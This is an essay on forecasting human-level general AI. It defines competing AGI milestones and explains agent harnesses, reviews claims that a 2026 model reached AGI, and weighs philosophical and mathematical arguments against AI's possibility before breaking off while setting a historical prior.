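# Human-Level General AI: Whether and When It Will Arrive, and Whether It Would Be Deployed in Software Agents

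## Define what is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Most earlier AI systems did one thing, such as play chess. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes AGI as a term that united a small community of researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the lean 1990s, when colleagues took them for cranks. AGI has since become the stated goal of large companies and has steered trillions of dollars of investment, and the term's meaning has shifted.

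A forecast about AGI usually combines three questions that need separate answers: whether anyone can build such a system, when, and whether it will run in software agents once it exists. Software agents, or "bots", are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. The alternative is tool AI, which returns information or plans and leaves every action to a person. People often mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another. A machine that proves a hard theorem has shown capability, but the proof doesn't show whether a bank would let it move money. Similarly, autonomy doesn't show capability, since a spam bot can post all night with almost no intelligence.

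The forecast is about strong AGI, an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The definition depends only on capability, so a system can qualify whether or not it has a body, is sold, or has experiences.

"Strong AI" has an older meaning, from the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms strong and weak AI in 1980. *The Turing Trap* (2022) quotes him as saying that the computer under weak AI is "a very powerful tool", while under strong AI it "really is a mind". Searle rejected strong AI in this sense. His best-known argument imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Even if Searle is right, a machine without a mind could still do the work of every accountant and chemist, so doubting machine consciousness is not in itself a reason to lower the odds of strong AGI.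 Searle's "tool" also differs from tool AI, because a system without a mind can still act on its own.

### From language model to agent

The systems nearest to AGI today grew out of language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Give a language model some text and it returns more text, then stops. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program, often called a harness, which runs a loop:

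1. The harness sends the model a goal, say to find out why a shop's checkout page fails and repair it, along with a list of tools: a file reader, a command line, a web browser.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, for example to open the error log.
3. The harness carries out the request and captures the result, which engineers call an observation.
4. The harness adds the observation to the record of the work so far and calls the model again.
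5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or money.

The record soon grows too long for the model to process at once, so most harnesses add some form of memory, such as a file of notes that the model writes and can read later.

The loop doesn't change the model, which is a tool when a person reads its suggestion and carries out step 3 by hand, and an agent when the harness carries out that step automatically. Many products fall between the two, stopping for approval only before risky actions.

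The design of the loop affects what the whole system can do. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test that places an agent in unfamiliar environments without written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities it covers as exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and acting. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning from one call to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A score on an agent task therefore measures the model and the loop together, and a forecaster who extrapolates from results in a poor harness will tend to predict too late a date.

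Familiar products vary in autonomy. A chatbot answers one message and waits for the next. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may read files, edit them and run tests many times before a person looks at the result. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that the usefulness and popularity of coding agents rose sharply early in the year. A scripted bot that buys tickets the moment they go on sale needs no approval, but it follows fixed rules and chooses almost nothing. The forecast concerns bots that make their own choices. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework accounts for this difference by rating autonomy separately from performance and breadth.

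In December 2026, AI far surpasses most people at some intellectual work and remains unreliable at other kinds. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI says that a stronger in-house model generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and checked it. Outside experts had not yet examined it. Agents can also complete long software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a measurement by the evaluator METR in which, as early as May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed 80% of software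 tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Results on other agent tests are more mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasters rarely predict "AGI" as such. They predict a milestone with conditions attached, and the conditions differ enough to move the answer by decades.

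In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones for human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For HLMI, they were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

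Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, HLMI would seem to bring full automation of labor immediately or soon after. Yet respondents put full automation almost seventy years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Their guesses include that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or that they read the question as being about adoption despite the instruction. The second misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. The term HLMI can also mislead, because an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can do most human professions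 at least as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than beating people at every task.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition based on job performance. The AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

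Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, runs a weak and a strong version of the AGI question. The weak version involves only software. One system has to pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The strong version is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists its conditions:

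- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions.
- On a broad question-and-answer test of expert knowledge, it scores at least 75% on every task and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

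A single unified system has to do all of this, so a combination of four specialist systems would not qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the strong version too strict because robotics lags behind other AI, and a system could do remote jobs long before it could build a model car. The article also considers it too loose because no condition covers long projects or original scientific ideas. The criticism is sound, and it makes the Metaculus date a poor stand-in for the date of strong AGI, since it could be too early or too late.

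*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The domains are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, accurate recall from long-term memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The test deliberately excludes physical skills and economic value.

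*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. A system that cannot store memories but has full marks elsewhere would score 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give it zero. The objection weakens the score as a measure of progress but not as a test of whether a system has reached AGI, since 100% requires full marks in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. These gaps matter more for a forecast about agents than the averaging does.

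The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI and tracks narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of these, the Automated Coder, in plain terms as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a numerical threshold: working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, the AI gets as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. A company at that threshold might still employ coders, because people and AI could get more done together than either could alone.

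*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The formal definition concerns "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. With 1% of the company's computing power, the AI must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

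TED-AI, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Formally, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, were it placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once.

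| Milestone | Autonomy | Price limit | Body | Commercial release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes ("unaided") | Cheaper than people | Yes, for physical tasks | No |
| Full automation of labor | Yes ("unaided") | Cheaper than people | Yes, for physical jobs | No |
| Expert panel's AGI | Not stated | At most 5 times human cost | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, weak | Only inside a video game | No | No | No |
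| Metaculus, strong | Only in the robot task | No | Yes | No, public announcement only |
| Ten cognitive domains | No | No | No | No |
| Automated Coder | Yes, for coding | 5% of company's computing power | No | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes, for AI research | 1% of company's computing power for research | No | No |
| TED-AI | Yes | A cap on computing power | No | No |

The expert panel's definition and TED-AI come closest to strong AGI. TED-AI sets a slightly higher standard, the ability of top experts, and the panel adds conditions about the market that are unrelated to ability. The panel's AGI is commercially available by definition, so a forecaster who multiplies the panel's forecast by a probability of release counts release twice. The definition doesn't settle whether the system would be released as an agent, because a company could sell it only as a chat service.

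A similar warning applies to each milestone with "Yes" under autonomy in the table. If a milestone requires machines to do whole jobs unaided, a forecast of its date also partly answers whether human-level AI would be deployed in software agents. The ten-domain definition does not answer any part of that question.

### Existence, deployment and transformation

RAND's study separates three stages that people often treat as one. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at scale. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may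 both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first installed electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But reaching users is only the second stage, so ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence about how soon the third will follow. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints can also keep a system at the first stage for some time. The OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was at that stage in September 2026, when it existed inside the company but the public could not use it.

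RAND's stages do not determine whether a system is used as an agent. A company can deploy a very capable system as a tool, and it can also run the same system as an agent internally without releasing it. Researchers call use inside the developer's own company internal deployment. "Deployed" is therefore ambiguous unless forecasters specify where the system is used and whether it is used as a tool or an agent.

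### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. It is most useful when written as a cumulative probability, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year. This curve starts near zero and never falls. The median is the year in which it crosses 50%, so a median of 2040 means even odds of arrival by 2040, not that the forecaster expects the milestone in that year. The level at which the curve flattens is the forecaster's probability that the milestone will ever arrive. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, their curve never passes 90%.

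A group's median forecast can mean more than one thing. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, and then averaged the curves. Their headline year is when the average curve crosses 50%. The expert panel instead reports the median expert's answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are put in order. A few extreme respondents can shift the year taken from the average curve but have little effect on the median expert's answer.

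A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens, and it is easy to misread. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the assumption that this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to conclude that experts give even odds of AGI by 2050. The arithmetic is different:

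P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional curve has to climb to 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the curve is roughly straight between the published points. (Multiplying two group medians gives only an approximation to what any one expert believes.)

The same rule connects the date of strong AGI to its use in agents:

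P(strong AGI running in agents by year t) = P(strong AGI by t) × P(it runs in agents by t, if it exists by t)

The probability that human-level AI arrives and the probability that it would be deployed in software agents have to refer to the same system. If the first comes from a survey about HLMI and the second from an argument about chatbots, their product is not a valid estimate for either system.

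### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people believe AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said, "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

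There is a serious case that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, so on this view AGI arrived with them and has been improving since. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a related argument by philosophers that people infer general intelligence in one another from behavior and conversation, without any single decisive test, so it would be unfair to demand more of machines.

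Critics dispute the claim on different grounds. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field who uses Astra, finds that it speeds up work he could do himself but lacks a creative spark. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney challenges the claim using the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Bach's objection concerns how a machine gets its abilities, so it would not count against strong AGI if the machine had them. Johnson's objection is directly relevant because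 she holds the claim to a stated standard of performance.

The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replies that Marcus helped to write the ten-domain definition and then moved to a stricter list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. This criticism has some merit, but the older definition gives Huang little support either. GPT-5 scored 57% on it a year earlier, with zero for memory storage, and Huang cited no score for Astra.

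Much of the disagreement disappears once someone picks a definition and checks a system against it. Astra meets the expert panel's condition of being commercially available, but its benchmark scores don't show whether it meets the price limit. On performance, a system that fails more than half of AutomationBench is a poor candidate for beating a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk job, even if benchmark tasks may be harder than ordinary work. Under the strong Metaculus definition, Astra might well pass the knowledge and programming conditions. That definition also requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, and OpenAI's headline results for Astra cover only software and reasoning. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* still showed an estimate of April 2030 after Astra's release, so its forecasters do not think the question is settled.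 A later model could become reliable enough at desk work to qualify as strong AGI under the panel's definition and still leave the Metaculus question open.

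## Test whether human-level AI can be built

People doubt human-level AI for two different reasons. Some think no machine could ever match a person, which would put the probability of strong AGI close to zero at every date. A forecaster who accepts an argument for impossibility should lower the level at which the probability curve flattens. Others think today's methods will stall and that finding better ones will take an unknown amount of time. A forecaster who expects this should keep the level the same and move the curve to later dates.

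### The case for possibility

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lays out the case as an argument with premises that a critic can deny one at a time:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore there will be human-level AI, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

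Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behavior. Chalmers thinks this is feasible because the brain consists of small-scale physical processes, which a computer can in principle simulate to any desired accuracy. The exception in the conclusion covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

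Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck. This reply has some force, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere.

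The argument works even if nobody ever emulates a brain, because emulation only shows that some machine could do what brains do, and engineers may find an easier one to build. Its conclusion falls short of strong AGI, since Chalmers sets the bar at an average person, while strong AGI has to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Emulating a good chemist, a good accountant and so on would close that gap, but perhaps at a price no employer would pay, and milestones such as HLMI require machines to be cheaper than people. Chalmers also allows that human-level AI could take centuries, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

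### Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas denies that the brain, or at least the mind, is a machine. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference. For any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system proved the sentence, it would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so the sentence is true.

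Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applies the theorem to minds:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetic it can produce matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person's mind is therefore not that machine.

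A programmer could add the missing sentence as an axiom, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

The problem is in the third step. A Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. The person knows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so people who were machines could not prove theirs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Lucas's answer that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and drop them. That may be so, but someone who corrects the errors they notice can still have others they haven't noticed.

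Paul Benacerraf also objected that a person might be a machine so complicated that nobody could write out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert, so people seem to have the same sort of limitation that Lucas finds in machines.

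The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, and Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a version of his in steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that the mathematician is F. The mathematician can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it, which contradicts the assumption that F captures all of the mathematician's reasoning. This version requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is sound, and the false proofs they have published are evidence against that. Penrose concludes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, so he rejects the idea that a computer could emulate it. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build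 devices that use the same processes.

Forecasting human-level AI doesn't require settling any of this. Lucas accepts that a machine may do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he calls the questions it can't answer "rather niggling". No job consists of asserting a particular machine's Gödel sentence, so being unable to do so wouldn't by itself prevent a machine from matching people at nearly all cognitive work, which is what strong AGI requires.

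### Understanding, skill and complexity

Searle's Chinese room argument is an objection to the premise that an emulated brain would amount to human-level AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle holds that computers manipulate symbols by rules of syntax without understanding what the symbols mean. But the thought experiment assumes perfect answers, so it can't show that a machine would answer badly. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behavior, as the definition of strong AGI does. If a lack of understanding did cause mistakes, they would show up in performance tests, where forecasters could count them.

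In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver or chess player sees what to do, drawing on a body and years of practice, and can't write that knowledge down for a programmer. Dreyfus therefore denied that any program working through explicit rules could emulate human intelligence. He was largely right about the AI of his day. Neural networks avoid the problem because nobody has to write the rules down. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the network's outputs improve. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's view leaves room for machines of this kind.

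The part of Dreyfus's case that survives concerns the body. The chapter on embodied AI in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), defends a version of it, arguing that text leaves out much of what everyone takes for granted about the physical world and that an agent that only reads or watches can't learn how to act. But the chapter treats this difficulty as unfinished engineering and finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents that match or exceed people.

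Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject emulation on more general grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They accept that the brain is physical but class it as a complex system, one that keeps changing and exchanging energy and information with its surroundings. They argue that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough for a computer to emulate it. That standard is too strict. Weather is also a complex system, and climate models produce realistic storms even though nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. Strong AGI likewise has to do a lawyer's work competently, which doesn't require predicting what a particular lawyer will say next. The book, which appeared a few months before ChatGPT, also has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that chatbots fall short of mastery,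 but machines have come much further than their argument suggested.

### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition is a form of computation, which implies that a program with human-like behavior exists. They deny that anyone can find it through machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a mathematical proof.

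The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data have no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and a human behavior *b*, drawn from a probability distribution *D*. A string of *n* bits describes each situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

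Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with non-negligible probability. van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They made it easy on purpose because they reasoned that if the easy version is infeasible, the real one must be too.

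The proof is by contradiction:

1. Start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program labels every input correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. On standard assumptions in computer science, the time that any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of the size of the input.
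3. Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it the samples from the puzzle, with inputs in place of situations and labels in place of behaviors.
4. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure often enough to make bad luck very unlikely.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is no perfect program.
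6. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

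Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that a cryptographic function has scrambled. The proof therefore rules out a method that could learn *every* such distribution. Human-like AI requires learning only the distribution of human behavior, which is full of structure, as when records of chess games obey the rules of chess. A method could learn that distribution well even if it failed completely on scrambled data.

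Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every line of the proof still holds, so it would also rule out learning to classify ImageNet, which neural networks did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Image networks succeeded partly because their design suits pictures, and Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof would have to account for such built-in biases. It would also need a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

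The reply is convincing, although Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior *is* learnable. Children are some evidence that it is. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then every child is a computational system that learns to act like a person from limited experience, helped by inherited biases. The theorem is also about AI that behaves like humans, which strong AGI doesn't have to do. Chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster with moves that grandmasters wouldn't consider.

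The hardest objection to dismiss to human-level AI being possible in principle is the old claim that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled. It seems reasonable to reserve a few percentage points of probability for this claim and for unnoticed errors in the argument, but none of these objections is strong enough to justify reserving much more.

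### Will current methods get there?

Most AI researchers who doubt that AGI is near think that today's systems lack something, but they don't disagree with Chalmers. According to Sarma and colleagues, evidence either way would come from whether the next, larger models can handle problems unlike their training data, cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Steady gains on familiar benchmarks would be weak evidence because both sides expect them.

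Skeptics often cite the AAAI report, which includes a survey with 475 respondents. On the question about AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Respondents were judging scaling alone, for all current approaches and not only language models, so their answers don't imply that AGI is impossible or even distant. They also chose which parts of the survey to answer (31% answered the part on embodied AI, for example), so the 76% may not represent all 475 respondents, let alone the field.

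The survey is also hard to score as a prediction. Besides making language models bigger, developers have trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before replying, and put them in agent loops. If those changes count as new ideas, the majority may turn out to be right about scaling even if AGI arrives soon. The Decoder reports that 60% in the same survey expected human-like thinking to require methods that are at least half symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and symbols. The leading systems of 2026 still have neural networks at their core, but they also run code and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools.

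Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reports. Sarma and colleagues summarize his argument that large language models (LLMs) lack an internal model of how the world works, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. LeCun proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns abstract representations by observing the world and does not generate text word by word.

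In lectures from 2023, LeCun supported the claim about planning with a calculation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has an independent probability *e* of making the answer permanently wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The calculation implies that models should still fail at long tasks, but the Mythos preview's results on three-hour software tasks show otherwise. It fails because it treats mistakes as permanent, while an agent that runs its code and sees it crash can go back and fix it.

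LeCun's point about world models has held up only in part. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against it, because the test covers both modeling an environment and planning in it. But the test's environments are simple and digital, so results like these barely test LeCun's claim that machines need sensory grounding to deal with the physical world.

François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can achieve high scores on any known task with enough training data, so a score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. His puzzles show a few examples of a hidden rule that transforms colored grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet expected that scaling up language models would not solve them, and for years he was right. GPT-4o scored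 about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Astra usually uses fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3, which comes close to the efficiency Chollet asked for, but this comparison leaves out the enormous amount of data used to train Astra.

Another objection is that these systems don't learn on the job. Training fixes a model's internal settings, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A new employee who makes a mistake in March will probably avoid it in June, whereas a model starts each assignment with the same settings and whatever notes its harness has kept. The Decoder lists continuous learning and long-term planning among the skills that current systems lack. The zeros GPT-4 and GPT-5 received for long-term memory storage reflect the same weakness in learning.

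If this weakness were decisive, agents should fail once a task outgrows what the model can process at once. So far developers have found ways around it, mostly by saving notes and records. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that such records can largely substitute for memory, at least within a single environment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major reason to expect a longer wait, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Still, this objection to current methods has weakened less than any other. Months of experience in one company, with its own customers and unwritten habits, are a harder test than an afternoon in a game, and an agent that reads a long file of notes may still not develop the judgment of someone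 who lived through the events.

There is also a worry about data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text at some point between 2026 and 2032. If human text were the only source of progress, gains should be slowing by now. Developers can generate new training material wherever a program can check the answers, which is one reason why mathematics and coding have advanced so fast. (Limits on chips and power are a separate matter and affect the date more than feasibility.)

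### What the mathematical proofs show

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence that machines can do original intellectual work. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which nobody had solved before, so it had no solution to copy from its training data. Formal proofs can also be checked line by line by a computer, which a persuasive style can't sway as it might a human reader.

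A major proof by an AI system is evidence against several skeptical predictions. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they stitch together fluent text from patterns in their training data without understanding it. Whether or not the models understand what they write, we wouldn't expect that kind of stitching to settle a famous open problem. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would make errors that no one could keep small. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of skepticism, which holds that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent better AI designs. A major proof doesn't refute that claim, because designing an AI system is a different task, but it makes a general inability to produce new ideas much less plausible.

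Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field for machines because a computer can check whether a proof is valid within minutes or hours. A model can fail a thousand times in private, with little consequence, and still deliver one valid proof, whereas a manager can't try a thousand reorganizations of a hospital and keep the best. In most senior jobs the goal is partly unclear, the results take months or years to appear, and people disagree about whether they were good. Neither FrontierMath nor a proof of an open problem tests work of that kind. Astra's weak result on AutomationBench shows that a system can excel at research mathematics and still be unreliable at business tasks that many people would find easier.

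Physical skill is a second gap, and its importance depends on the milestone. According to the AAAI chapter on embodied AI, researchers can't yet build an agent that matches people across a broad range of physical tasks, though they may have most of the components. Slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI and the strong Metaculus milestone, but not the expert panel's AGI or TED-AI. For those two, the main open question is whether systems that excel when answers are easy to check can become equally good when answers are hard to check.

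## Set a starting probability from history

If people can build human-level AI, forecasters still have to estimate when. Impressive results from the latest model can easily sway them, so it helps to set a starting probability, called a prior, from history and adjust it afterwards. The relevant history is how long people have tried to build human-level AI without success, and how long comparable projects have taken. The calculations below assume that strong AGI does not exist at the end of 2026.

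### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His method works equally well for a run of failures:

1. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success.
2. Before the first trial, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
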